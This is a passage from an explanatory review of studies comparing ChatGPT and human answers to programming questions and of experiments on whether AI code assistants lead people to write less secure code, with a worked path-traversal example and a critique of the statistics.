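The press introduced other changes. Business Insider's *ChatGPT has a style over substance trick that seems to dupe people* (2023) said at the top that programmers "often prefer" ChatGPT's wrong answers. Further down, it put the preference for ChatGPT at "a startling 40%" without mentioning that participants preferred the human answers the other 60 percent of the time. The article noted that only 12 programmers took part, but wrongly said they judged answers to 2,000 questions, which was the number in the separate language analysis. Each participant saw at most eight questions.

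Tech Monitor's subheading, "Users prefer ChatGPT answers on software", reverses the study's finding. The same article stated that 34 percent of users preferred ChatGPT's answers, but the study's 34.82 percent was a share of comparisons. A participant could prefer ChatGPT's answer on one question and the human answer on the next. "34 percent of users" suggests that about four of the twelve participants consistently preferred ChatGPT, which the study didn't report.

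ITPro also reported the 77 percent figure without its context, saying that more than three quarters of the "preferred answers" were wrong. That is true only of the preferred answers that came from ChatGPT. Among all the preferred answers, including the human ones, about 27 percent were wrong, counting the accepted human answers as correct, as the researchers did. An ITPro reader could easily conclude that programmers choose badly most of the time.

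HotHardware's *Why You Shouldn't Trust ChatGPT's Answers To Software Engineering Questions* first put the rate of overlooked errors at "some 40%" and, one sentence later, raised it to "nearly half the time".

Some coverage was more careful. Tangermann, in *ChatGPT Actually Gets Half of Programming Questions Wrong*, reported that participants tended to rate the Stack Overflow answers higher, and correctly described the 39.34 percent as the rate of missed errors. However, Tangermann wrongly said the human answers scored higher on comprehensiveness, on which ChatGPT was marginally ahead. Novak (2024), in *ChatGPT is wrong a lot when it answers programming questions, study says*, quoted both corrected figures from the abstract of the final version, which the researchers presented in May 2024.

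The broader claim continued to appear after the correction. That same month, Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) said people were "more likely to trust" ChatGPT's answers because it was so polite and well-spoken. But the participants had rated ChatGPT's answers lower than Stack Overflow's for correctness, by more than a full point on a five-point scale.

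## Later comparisons of chatbot and human answers

Headlines saying that programmers prefer ChatGPT were wrong about the Purdue study, in which participants chose ChatGPT's answer 35 percent of the time. They would have been right about another experiment from the same year. Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, had 30 Java developers compare ChatGPT's answers with answers from Stack Overflow. The developers preferred ChatGPT's in 203 of 300 comparisons, or 68 percent. (The first author, Md Mahir Asef Kabir of Virginia Tech, is not the Kabir who led the Purdue study.)

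### Thirty Java developers

The researchers drew 32 questions from 130 Stack Overflow threads that programmers had linked to in Java files on GitHub, and gave each participant ten. The human answer was either the accepted one or the one with the most votes. Participants saw the answers in random order and didn't know where they came from. They could search the web, but the researchers asked them to avoid Stack Overflow and ChatGPT. Participants took 30 to 40 minutes for the ten pairs, about as long per pair as the Purdue participants took. Most were fairly new to Java. Twenty had one or two years' experience, and only two had more than five.

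They preferred ChatGPT's answers for every type of question:

| Type of question | What the asker wants | Questions | Preferred ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task | Code that does a given job | 18 | 64% |
| Optimisation | A faster or simpler version of working code | 7 | 65% |
| Comprehension | An explanation or comparison of concepts | 4 | 83% |
| Debugging | The reason why some code fails | 2 | 60% |
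| Other | | 1 | 67% |

The lead was largest for comprehension questions, where the explanation is the whole answer. But the percentages for the smaller groups depend heavily on a few questions. All 30 participants judged the same two debugging questions and the same "other" question, which together accounted for 90 of the 300 choices.

Participants also rated each answer as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. They rated ChatGPT's answers correct more often than the human answers (231 times to 206) and were unsure about them less often (40 times to 69). They rated the two incorrect about equally often (29 times and 25). This may be because ChatGPT's answers looked more trustworthy than they were, or because their explanations made them easier to check.

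To find out what went with a preference for ChatGPT, the researchers calculated correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Participant's judgment | Correlation with preferring ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer is correct | 0.26 |
| The Stack Overflow answer is correct | −0.27 |
| ChatGPT's answer is more readable | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT's answer is more informative | 0.73 |

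Kabir, Hassan and colleagues concluded that readability and informativeness drove the preferences and that correctness did not. Their figures don't strongly support the idea that style matters more than substance. Participants marked most of the answers as correct, about 77 percent of ChatGPT's and 69 percent of the human ones, and a quality that both answers share can't explain a choice between them. The researchers mention this possibility themselves.

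The survey's design also made the two large correlations more likely. Participants rated readability and informativeness by comparing the two answers, as they did when stating a preference, but they rated the correctness of each answer separately. A person who prefers one answer overall will tend to score it higher on any comparison. Readability and informativeness also correlated with each other at 0.73, so participants may hardly have distinguished between them. The correctness ratings measured only whether participants thought each answer was correct.

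### Why the two results differ

The most likely reason for the gap between 68 and 35 percent is that ChatGPT's answers were better in the Java study. Its researchers compared all 130 pairs of answers themselves and found none "fundamentally wrong", while five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the Purdue survey contained an error. The Purdue researchers used a stricter standard. They counted a single misused term as an error, whereas an answer in the Java study could have several small mistakes and still not be fundamentally wrong. Even so, the Java developers probably saw few answers that would have failed outright.

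When two answers are both sound, it is sensible to choose the clearer one. One question asked how to read and write the Windows registry, where Windows keeps its settings, from a Java program. ChatGPT recommended a library and gave two short examples. The most popular Stack Overflow answer gave readers a 386-line class from another project to copy, without explaining how it worked. This was one of 97 questions, out of 130, for which the researchers preferred ChatGPT's answer.

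The questions also suited ChatGPT. All the threads dated from before September 2021, when its training data ended, so that data may have included the human answers. Programmers had found the threads useful enough to cite in their own code. Popularity alone probably doesn't explain the low number of errors, because in the Purdue audit 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers to popular questions were incorrect.

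The same version of ChatGPT did much worse when its code had to fit into an existing program. Kabir, Hassan and colleagues gave it 48 Java files with a requested change to each, and its revision matched the original developers' in only 22 cases. One method was supposed to check whether a network port was free on a named computer, but ChatGPT's version ignored the computer's name. Some of the 26 mismatches were reasonable alternatives, so not all of them were errors. The researchers reported that they had to read every line to find the problems, and warned that developers in a hurry might accept such code blindly.

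The Purdue results don't fit well with the idea that programmers simply prefer ChatGPT's answers when they are correct and human answers when ChatGPT is wrong. On a rough reconstruction, the Purdue participants chose ChatGPT's answer even less often when it was correct than when it was wrong, although this rests on only three questions. The two studies also differed in programming languages, participants and the quality of the human answers, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

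### Hardware questions and newer models

Both experiments used GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues compared human answers with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4. Their questions were about hardware description languages such as Verilog and VHDL, which engineers use to describe electronic circuits in code. Mistakes can be expensive because some appear only late in a chip's design.

The researchers collected 6,246 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers and took a sample of 363. A randomly chosen model answered each one. Nineteen engineers with one to three years' experience then judged the answers, with a single engineer for each question:

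| | Human answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Better to read (6.6% ties) | 35.1% | 58.3% |
| Redundant, such as several overlapping solutions | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Verbose, with unnecessary background or summaries | 5.8% | 69.1% |

If 69.1 percent of the models' answers were verbose and 58.3 percent were better to read, then at least 27 percent were both. For those questions, the engineer found the model's answer verbose but still more pleasant to read. Headings, complete sentences or a clear order may have made up for the extra text, but the survey did not ask about these separately.

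The 58.3 percent is not directly comparable to Purdue's 35 percent, because the engineers chose the better reading experience rather than the answer they would rather have. Someone can enjoy reading one answer and use the other. The questionnaire also printed the source under each title, so a liking for AI or a dislike of it could have raised or lowered the result. Hiding the source might not have helped much, since the Purdue participants guessed it correctly four times out of five.

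In 49.0 percent of cases, the model's answer didn't fully cover the main point of the accepted answer: 41.3 percent covered part of it and 7.7 percent missed it altogether. Hu and colleagues note that these answers weren't necessarily wrong, since a circuit can have several good designs and the accepted answer describes the one that satisfied the asker. They didn't run the code through hardware design tools, because many of the answers were fragments that such tools can't process. Their summary statement that the models "supply correct content" and bury it in padding goes further than their evidence, because they didn't measure how much of the content was correct.

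The team also built a system that removes padding from answers. Several language models debate which of the proposed solutions to keep, then cut or compress the rest. The system shortened the background material by 31 percent on average. Comparing the long and short versions of each answer could have helped test whether length persuades readers, but the debate could also remove bad solutions, so the two versions might differ in more than length. A language model scored the results, and humans rated only 40 answers as a check. Whether engineers prefer the short versions has not been tested.

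### What people choose in coding chats

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) analyses choices people made while working on their own problems, rather than at a researcher's request as in the experiments described so far. It uses a method called TRACE to compare these choices with those of 13 AI judges, models that pick the better of two answers. Researchers often use such judges because they are cheaper than people.

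Part of the data comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a request, receives answers from two models and votes for one. The researchers selected 500 votes on coding requests. They also used about 500 choices from a tool that suggests code as a programmer types and about 500 from one that edits code on instruction. The study can show which qualities people favor when they choose between two chatbot answers, but not whether they prefer chatbot answers to human ones, because all the answers came from models.

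The analysis starts with a list of about ten criteria for each setting, such as "Code Explanation and Clarity". Some came from a language model and others from engineers' written reasons for their choices. Another model then compared each pair of answers, A and B, on every criterion, scoring −1 if A did better, 1 if B did better and 0 if they were equal.

Next, the researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options. It gives each criterion a weight *w* and combines the weights with the scores *s*:

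log-odds of choosing B = constant + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

A computer adjusts the weights until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. A large positive weight means that the answer that did better on that criterion tended to win, after allowing for the other criteria. The researchers fitted the weights once for the human choices and once for each AI judge, then subtracted the human weight from the judge's for each criterion.

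In coding chats, several judges gave explanation more weight than people did. The gap was 0.36 for GPT-5 and between 0.28 and 0.33 for three others. Mittal and colleagues summarise this as judges preferring longer explanations and humans preferring shorter ones, but the gap alone doesn't establish that. If two answers are equal except that B explains its code better, and the constant is left out, a human weight of 0 means that people choose B half the time and GPT-5 chooses it 59 percent of the time. With a human weight of 0.5, those figures are 62 and 70 percent. The gap in weights is the same in both cases, but in the second people like explanations too, only less than GPT-5 does.

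The criterion contrasts clear, detailed explanations with ones that lack clarity and detail, rather than counting words. A separate criterion, "Focus and Conciseness", comes closer to measuring padding, and none of the 13 judges differed detectably from people on it.

The choice of chats also matters, because the researchers kept requests to write or change code and dropped those that mainly asked for an explanation. People may want long commentary when they ask what a bug means but find it a nuisance when they want the bug fixed. About a third of the questions in the Purdue audit were conceptual, and the Java developers favoured ChatGPT most on comprehension questions.

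Even with these limits, the results weaken the claim that longer answers are generally more persuasive. People gave more weight than several judges did to solutions that suited the details of their problem, and these differences were larger than those in the weight given to explanation. When the Purdue participants praised completeness, they may have meant that an answer covered everything they needed, not that it was long. TRACE can't show whether detail makes *wrong* answers more attractive, because nobody checked which answers were right.

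The AI judges were also poor substitutes for the users. In the chat setting, the best judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with the user's vote 57.6 percent of the time, and many judges changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Even the majority choice of a group of human annotators, tested on 30 of the chats, matched the original user's vote only 70 percent of the time.

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch between experts' and models' preferences when correctness was not being judged. They showed 73 experts nearly 3,000 pairs of Python snippets that solved the same problem but differed in features such as the number of comments. Most of the models they tested gave more extreme ratings than the experts. One version of GPT-5 came closer to the experts' overall spread of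 ratings but often disagreed with them about particular pairs.

### How good a yardstick is the accepted answer?

The Purdue researchers compared ChatGPT's answers with accepted answers, which they also used as a reference for finding ChatGPT's errors. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, provide some evidence on how often other people agree with the asker's choice of accepted answer. They were studying whether askers favour answers by men, so they needed an independent judgment of which answers were best.

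The researchers chose short questions with exactly two answers and recruited people with jobs in information technology through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Ten people judged each question. They saw the text without votes, names or the mark showing which answer was accepted, and said which answer was better and how confident they were. After the researchers removed careless participants, 184 questions remained. The answer with the most support, weighted by confidence, was the accepted one in 66 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

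The other 34 percent of accepted answers were not necessarily wrong. The asker had the actual problem and could try the code, while the raters judged short texts on a crowdsourcing site. The raters also disagreed a good deal, with an agreement score of only 0.30. Both answers may often have worked, making the choice a matter of taste.

Even when both answers come from people, about a third of the time independent raters do not choose the accepted one. Some of the Purdue participants' choices of ChatGPT may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement about what makes a good answer, rather than a chatbot's style. The raters' figure and the Purdue figure aren't directly comparable, because one counts individual choices and the other counts the combined verdicts of up to ten people. The Purdue study had no baseline of its own for this disagreement, because it did not also show participants pairs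 of human answers.

Automatically scoring answers against the accepted answer creates further problems. In *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025) put 768 questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and to LLaMA-2-7b, a small model from Meta that people can run on their own computers. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, then scored how closely that list matched the accepted answer's list, with identical texts scoring 1. ChatGPT averaged 0.642 and LLaMA 0.617.

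Two of the researchers' own examples show that this similarity, which they treat as a sign of reliability, can be a poor guide to correctness. One person had a Java table of colour names and codes, and wanted the names that had no code. LLaMA's program looked much like the human one and scored 0.89, but it returned a list of blanks because it collected the missing codes instead of the names. Another person asked how to export a fillable PDF form from Power BI, a program for business reports. The accepted answer was that this wasn't possible. ChatGPT correctly said the same and added some alternatives, but scored only 0.10.

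Da Silva and colleagues then asked the two models to rate how similar the answers were in meaning. The models' ratings agreed with each other hardly better than chance, with an agreement score of 0.02, and neither model's ratings agreed well with a researcher's. ChatGPT's ratings weren't very consistent when it repeated the task, with a score of 0.34.

In the Montréal study, ChatGPT's answers were no less similar to human answers for questions asked after its release than for earlier ones, whereas the Purdue researchers found more errors in answers to later questions. But the earlier Montréal questions dated from July to November 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended, while the earlier Purdue questions went back much further. This difference is consistent with the idea that ChatGPT did better on questions whose answers it might have seen in training. The least similar answers in the Montréal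 study most often concerned frameworks and libraries, particularly their less popular features and unwritten conventions.

### How often current chatbots are wrong

No one appears to have repeated the Purdue audit with a 2026 model, so no newer figure is directly comparable to its 52 percent. Several newer measurements give some idea of current error rates, but they use different questions and definitions of an error.

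*RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15 questions about real projects, adapted from programmers' code review comments. Such questions are harder than most on Stack Overflow because the answer depends on the surrounding program. The researchers spent an average of 12 hours per question on a marking scheme and wrote small programs to prove the right answers. Grok 4 scored highest with 69 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with about 68 percent each.

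No model answered more than two of the 15 questions perfectly in every trial. Answers lost points for omitting relevant details even if everything in them was true, so this result makes the models look worse than they were. More worryingly, an average of 58.3 percent of responses across the models contained a false statement. But this average includes weaker models, the test had only 15 questions, and even the best models date from 2025.

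Those models also had trouble with short factual questions about computing. In *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100 on average and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.3.

The most recent figures come from Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, who published the full record of a project in which Claude models wrote a 21,000-line Python program over several weeks. The program recovers undocumented data formats from Apple software. Leith gave 678 instructions and wrote none of the code. Language models helped to break Claude's replies into separate claims and check them against the project's files. Claude's accuracy depended on what kind of claim it was making:

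| Kind of claim | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Reporting or verifying a fact | 94.3% |
| Explaining how existing code works | 91.1% |
| Diagnosing the cause of a problem | 89.3% |
| Proposing a change to the design | 79.4% |

Roughly one in every four or five replies contained at least one error. This is consistent with the higher figures in the table because a reply usually makes several claims. If each claim independently had a 93 percent chance of being right, a reply with four claims would contain an error about a quarter of the time.

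Like the Purdue researchers, Leith counted a reply as faulty if any part of it was wrong, so 20 to 25 percent is the most comparable current figure to their 52 percent. It suggests a large improvement but can't measure one, because it comes from one user and one unusual project, and because Claude could read the program's files and run tests, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 had only the text of a question. Before Claude's code became part of the program, the same tests caught errors in 14.3 percent of the pieces it wrote. The explanations and proposals in its replies had no such automatic check.

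How often a preference for chatbot answers leads readers to choose wrong ones depends partly on the chatbot's error rate. In the Purdue survey, where five of eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, participants preferred a wrong one in about 27 percent of comparisons. If one answer in five were wrong, and readers preferred the same proportion of wrong answers, that share would drop to about 9 percent. The share could be higher, though, if the remaining errors were harder to spot.

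## The Stanford experiment on code security and confidence

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) asked people to write programs and then checked the code for flaws, whereas participants in the comparisons described so far judged finished answers. Of the 47 participants, 33 had an AI code assistant and 14 did not. On most tasks, the assisted participants wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The researchers, from Stanford University, released a preprint in 2022 and presented the final version at CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2023.

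### The participants and the assistant

The researchers recruited 54 people through mailing lists and word of mouth at two American universities and four companies. Seven failed a short test of basic programming knowledge or quit. Of the 47 who remained, 40 were students, mostly undergraduates, and seven were professionals.

The researchers assigned participants at random, with two-to-one odds of getting the assistant, because they also wanted to observe how people used it. About 30% of each group had taken a computer security class (10 of the 33 participants with the assistant and 4 of the 14 without it). The unassisted group had a median of six years' programming experience, compared with four for the assisted group, although two assisted participants had more than 40 years.

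The assistant ran on Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on large amounts of public code. It continued whatever text a participant typed, such as the first line of a function or a comment describing what the function should do, but did not hold a conversation. The participant could then copy the result into the program. Both groups could also visit any website, including Stack Overflow, so the experiment compared programming with the assistant and the web to programming with the web alone.

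Participants knew from the instructions that the problems were "security-related", so they had more warning than the Android programmers in the experiment by Acar and colleagues.

### The tasks and the grading

Participants had up to two hours for six tasks, in random order. The researchers later dropped one, which asked for a function that displays a user's text in a browser, because the wording was too vague. These are the other five:

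| Task | Language | What the program should do | A typical security mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Python | Encrypt and decrypt a text with a given key | Using a cipher that is easy to break |
| Signing | Python | Sign a message with a given key, so that others can check who sent it | Using predictable random numbers, which can reveal the key |
| Directory | Python | Open a file, but only if it is inside the directory `/safedir` | Opening files outside the directory |
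| SQL | JavaScript | Add a student's name and age to a database | Allowing SQL injection |
| Number formatting | C | Turn the number 7000000 into the text "7,000,000" | Writing past the end of the memory reserved for the text |

Two researchers graded every program separately for correctness and security. For most tasks, the security grades were secure, partially secure and insecure, with separate categories for code that was unfinished or impossible to assess. The graders' agreement on security ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 across tasks. When they disagreed, three researchers discussed the program and the majority decided. Two of them also watched recordings of the participants' screens to trace the source of each mistake.

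Grading the two qualities separately meant a program could get a security grade even if it did not work. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, call this a common pitfall and recommend testing whether code works before examining its security. Acar and colleagues had done that, but this limited their comparison to the people who finished.

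The Stanford percentages include everyone in a group, even people whose code was broken or missing. Giving up on the signing task therefore lowered a group's share of secure answers, while giving up on the SQL task lowered its share of answers with an injection flaw, which made the group look more secure.

### Results by task

The paper reports percentages, and the sizes of the groups give the number of people behind each one:

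| Task | Outcome | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Fully secure | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Directory | Fully secure | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| SQL | Injection flaw | 12 of 33 (36%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Number formatting | Correct, with commas | 5 of 33 (15%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Number formatting | Worked in part | 12 of 33 (36%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Number formatting | Did not work | 16 of 33 (48%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

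The assisted group also wrote less secure code on the encryption task. Partly because of the assistant, 36 percent of its users chose a trivially weak cipher, and 58 percent left out a check that nobody had altered the encrypted message. A program with either flaw still encrypts and decrypts text, so it appears to work.

Insecure code could also work correctly in the signing task. Participants had to use ECDSA, which needs a new secret number for each signature. If that number is predictable or repeats, an attacker can calculate the signing key, but each signature still passes verification. The assistant tended to suggest libraries that were described as insecure in their own documentation. One participant, who had been programming for 44 years, received a solution that used such a library but was missing a line. He worked out from the error message which library to load, wrote tests to check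 that the signature worked, and submitted the program once it passed them.

On the SQL task, the assistant sometimes used placeholders, but more often it inserted the user's text directly into the command. The assistant was involved in 10 of the 12 flawed programs in its group. People who rely on an assistant for most of their code will also make most of their mistakes with it, so this count doesn't show that they would have avoided the flaw on their own. Only a comparison with the unassisted group can address that, and one person in 14 in that group made the same mistake.

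On the C task, assisted participants more often wrote a partly working program but less often a fully correct one, and the two groups' code differed little in security. Codex often produced code in the wrong programming language. One participant got C by adding "function in c" to her request, then asked for commas. The resulting program passed her tests, but it reserved one character too few for the text and failed on some large numbers. Other participants left out the commas, which made the task easier and gave them fewer chances to make a security mistake.

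### Why checking for "/safedir" is not enough

On the directory task, one participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then asked it to refuse files outside `/safedir`. The new version checked whether the path started with `/safedir`, and the participant submitted it. In Python, such a function might look like this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    if path.startswith("/safedir"):
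        return open(path)
    return None
```

A careful beginner might test it with a file inside the directory and one outside. Both tests would succeed, as the first two rows show:

| Path | What the function does | Should the file open? |
|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | Opens it | Yes |
| `/etc/passwd` | Refuses | No |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | Opens `/etc/passwd` | No |
| `/safedir-private/salaries.txt` | Opens it | No |
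| `/safedir/shortcut`, a link to `/etc/passwd` | Opens `/etc/passwd` | No |

In a path, `..` means "go up one level". The third path starts with `/safedir`, so the function accepts it. The operating system then enters `/safedir`, goes back up, and opens a file that lists the computer's user accounts. The fourth path belongs to a different directory whose name begins with the same letters. In the last row, `shortcut` is a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, and its path doesn't show where it leads.

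Security specialists call this path traversal. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes almost the same mistake in Java. The program deletes any file whose path starts with `/safe_dir/`, so an attacker can make it delete `/safe_dir/../important.dat`. Removing `../` from the path doesn't reliably prevent the attack either. In another of the catalogue's examples, a program removes only the first `../` from `../../../etc/passwd`, and the remaining two lead out of the directory.

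The safer approach is to find out where the path really leads and check that location:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    root = os.path.realpath("/safedir")
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([root, real]) == root:
        return open(real)
    return None
```

The function `realpath` follows every `..` and every link to the actual location. Then `commonpath` compares whole directory names, so `/safedir-private` no longer passes for `/safedir`. The documentation of Python's *os.path* warns against using a similar function, `commonprefix`, for this purpose because it compares one character at a time. (Even the version above has a gap if an attacker can change a link between the check and the opening of the file.)

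Perry and colleagues graded a solution as fully secure if it had no security mistakes, partially secure if it blocked either `..` or links, and insecure if it blocked neither. The function with `startswith` would have counted as insecure but correct, because a program counted as correct if it could open files inside `/safedir`. The task explicitly ruled out access to other files, but the graders treated that requirement as part of security.

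Most participants who solved the task securely already knew that they had to resolve the path first, or learned it while searching the web. In July 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) described the same mistake in a published program that gives AI tools access to selected directories on a computer. The program could open files in a directory whose name began with the name of a permitted one. A companion notice, GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), reported that links could also be used to get outside the permitted directories. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the first flaw as high severity in its *CVE-2025-53110* (2025).

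### How strong the security result is

The unassisted group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about 7 percentage points. The 21 percent for secure signing is three people, and the 7 percent for SQL injection is one.

Researchers usually judge such differences by their p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large if the assistant had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05, and several of the single-task comparisons met that standard. For SQL injection, an earlier version of the paper reports a p-value just under 0.041. But if one more unassisted participant had made the SQL mistake, the same calculation would have given about 0.13. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups, gives about 0.07 for both the SQL and the signing results, and 0.21 for fully secure directory answers.

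Perry and colleagues also used logistic regression to adjust for other differences between participants, such as whether they had taken a security class. When they pooled the five tasks, the p-value was 0.056, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one in 18 such experiments. The result doesn't show that the assistant was harmless, since 0.056 is almost as strong evidence of a difference as 0.049. But it is weaker than the abstract's statement that assisted participants wrote "significantly less secure code".

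For encryption alone, p was 0.018, which would normally count as significant, but it missed the threshold corrected for multiple tests. The researchers tested several tasks, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an assistant had no effect, five independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about 23 percent of the time. Researchers lower the threshold to compensate. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which the paper cites, the smallest of five p-values must be no higher than 0.01 to count as significant by itself.

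The size of the effect on encryption is also very uncertain. In the earlier version of the paper, where p was 0.046, the best estimate was that the assistant cut the odds of a reasonably secure answer to about a fifth, with a margin of error from a twenty-fifth to almost no change. In the same regression, not having taken a security class reduced the odds nearly as much as having the assistant. Only four answers to the signing task were secure, too few for the regression to separate the effects of the assistant, training and experience.

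A larger experiment would have given more reliable results. Jost and colleagues calculated before their own study that they needed 53 people in each of three groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the effect, because a difference between small groups has to be large to reach significance.

The finding is still worth taking seriously. The assisted group's code was less secure on four of the five tasks, and the recordings show participants keeping weak ciphers and unsafe queries that the assistant had suggested. This assistant plausibly led its users into some common security mistakes, but the experiment is too small to establish how often.

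The study also can't support a general claim about AI and faulty code. On the signing and directory tasks, the two groups produced working programs at fairly similar rates, and in C fewer assisted participants ended up with nothing usable. Yet in early 2023 Stanford's electrical engineering department summarised the study under a headline that said relying on AI tends to make code "buggier", which suggests code that doesn't work. The assistant was also a 2022 model. More recent assistants make different mistakes, though *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, found that these assistants still leave out security measures unless the user asks for them.

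### Who was confident

For each task, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The assisted group's average rating was higher than the unassisted group's on every task.

A group can be more confident without being overconfident, if its work is better. So it matters how people rated answers that were in fact insecure. The earlier version of the paper gives these averages:

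| Task | Secure answers, with assistant | Insecure answers, with assistant | Secure answers, without | Insecure answers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 2.00 |
| Signing | 5.00 | 3.43 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| Directory | 3.25 | 3.94 | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| SQL | 3.42 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| Number formatting | 3.38 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.80 |

On all five tasks, participants with insecure answers were more confident if they had used the assistant. Unassisted participants had some sense of whether their code was secure, since those with secure answers were more confident than those with insecure ones on every task, though only slightly on the directory task. In the assisted group, this was true on only two tasks, and on encryption, directory and number formatting, those with insecure answers were more confident.

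Many of these averages come from only a few people. The 5.00 for secure signing is one person's rating, and so is the 2.00 for the only unassisted participant with an SQL injection flaw. The assisted participants were not certain of themselves, as their averages for insecure answers lie mostly between 3 ("neither agree nor disagree") and 4 ("agree").

The assisted participants also rated how much they had trusted the AI to produce secure code. On every task, the average rating was higher among those with insecure answers. On the directory task it was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. On the signing task the averages were 3.53 and 1.0, though again only one person had a secure answer.

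Programmers' prior knowledge of the security problem may explain both their secure answers and their low trust ratings. Someone who already knows about `..` will notice that the assistant's check is inadequate, fix it, and afterwards say that they didn't trust the assistant. Someone who doesn't know about it will see a working function and have no reason for distrust. If so, telling an uninformed programmer to be more suspicious might not help much.

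### What participants copied and changed

The researchers also measured trust by what people did, using the share of the assistant's outputs that participants copied directly into their programs:

| Task | No security experience | Security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Directory | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| SQL | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| Number formatting | 0% | 0% |

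People with security experience copied much less on the encryption and SQL tasks, but not on the others. Perry and colleagues write that experienced participants copied less on "most questions", which is true only counting the 0.3-point difference on the directory task. Experience may have helped where the danger was familiar, since SQL injection is a standard topic in security courses, while the flaw in the signing libraries was harder to recognise.

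Measuring copying alone misses outputs that people adapt or retype. The researchers therefore calculated the edit distance between each final answer and the assistant's most similar output, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. 87 percent of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. Insecure answers ranged from exact copies to completely different code.

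So secure answers seldom came straight from the assistant. The researchers took this to mean that users have to make informed changes to get secure code. But a large edit distance could mean either that someone repaired the assistant's code or that they ignored it and wrote their own. Editing also doesn't make code safer by itself, since many people with insecure answers had edited a great deal too.

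Only 1 percent of participants' requests mentioned security, although they knew that the problems were security-related. About a third of the requests consisted largely of the assistant's previous output, which participants fed back in so that the model would continue or improve it. This could preserve a mistake. One participant accepted an unsafe signing library in an early reply and kept sending back code that used it, so every later reply used it too. Such requests were much less common among participants who ended up with secure answers.

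Participants who changed the assistant's settings did better. The temperature setting controls how much the model's outputs vary by changing how often it picks a less likely continuation. On the encryption task, 20 percent of the people who adjusted it had insecure answers, compared with 70 percent of those who didn't. On the directory task, the figures were 50 and 81 percent. Adjusting the temperature may have helped by giving people several versions to compare. But about half of the assisted participants never adjusted it on any task, and those who did may have been more persistent or more skilled.

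### Confidence without polished prose

The twelve programmers in the Purdue study partly attributed their mistakes to ChatGPT's polite, textbook-like writing. That can't explain the Stanford results, because Codex returned code with at most a few comments, and no prose assuring users that the function was safe.

Some participants gave other reasons for trusting the assistant. One, who described herself as very weak at JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did". Another trusted it because "it used library functions", as good code often does. A third wasn't sure whether an encryption key had to be a prime number, but decided to "trust my AI for now" and test the code later, though a test might never have revealed the problem.

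Tidy code may also persuade people much as tidy prose does. A function with sensible names and a well-known library looks like the work of a competent programmer, and on these tasks it usually ran. Most programmers take running code as strong evidence that they have solved the problem, but it is little evidence that the code is secure. However, participants without the assistant were less confident, even though their programs often ran too. The experiment can't separate these influences because it didn't vary how the code looked or whether participants believed an AI had written it.

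The assistant may also have raised participants' confidence by saving them from searching for a library. Without it, they had to find a library to sign a message, and its documentation might warn them that it was insecure. Participants who got the library's name from Codex could load it and see a valid signature without opening the documentation.

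## Later experiments on AI assistants and code security

Four other experiments have compared how securely people program with and without an AI tool. None matched the Stanford result. Overall, participants' code was neither significantly less nor significantly more secure with the tool. The oldest experiment came out three months before the Stanford preprint, and the two newest are from 2026.

### Bugs in a shopping list

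In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C and gave a randomly chosen half of them an AI assistant. The assistant ran on a Codex model, as in the Stanford experiment, but it worked inside the editor and suggested a few lines at a time, which the student could accept or ignore. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions, including ones to add an item and save the list, and all of them could search the web.

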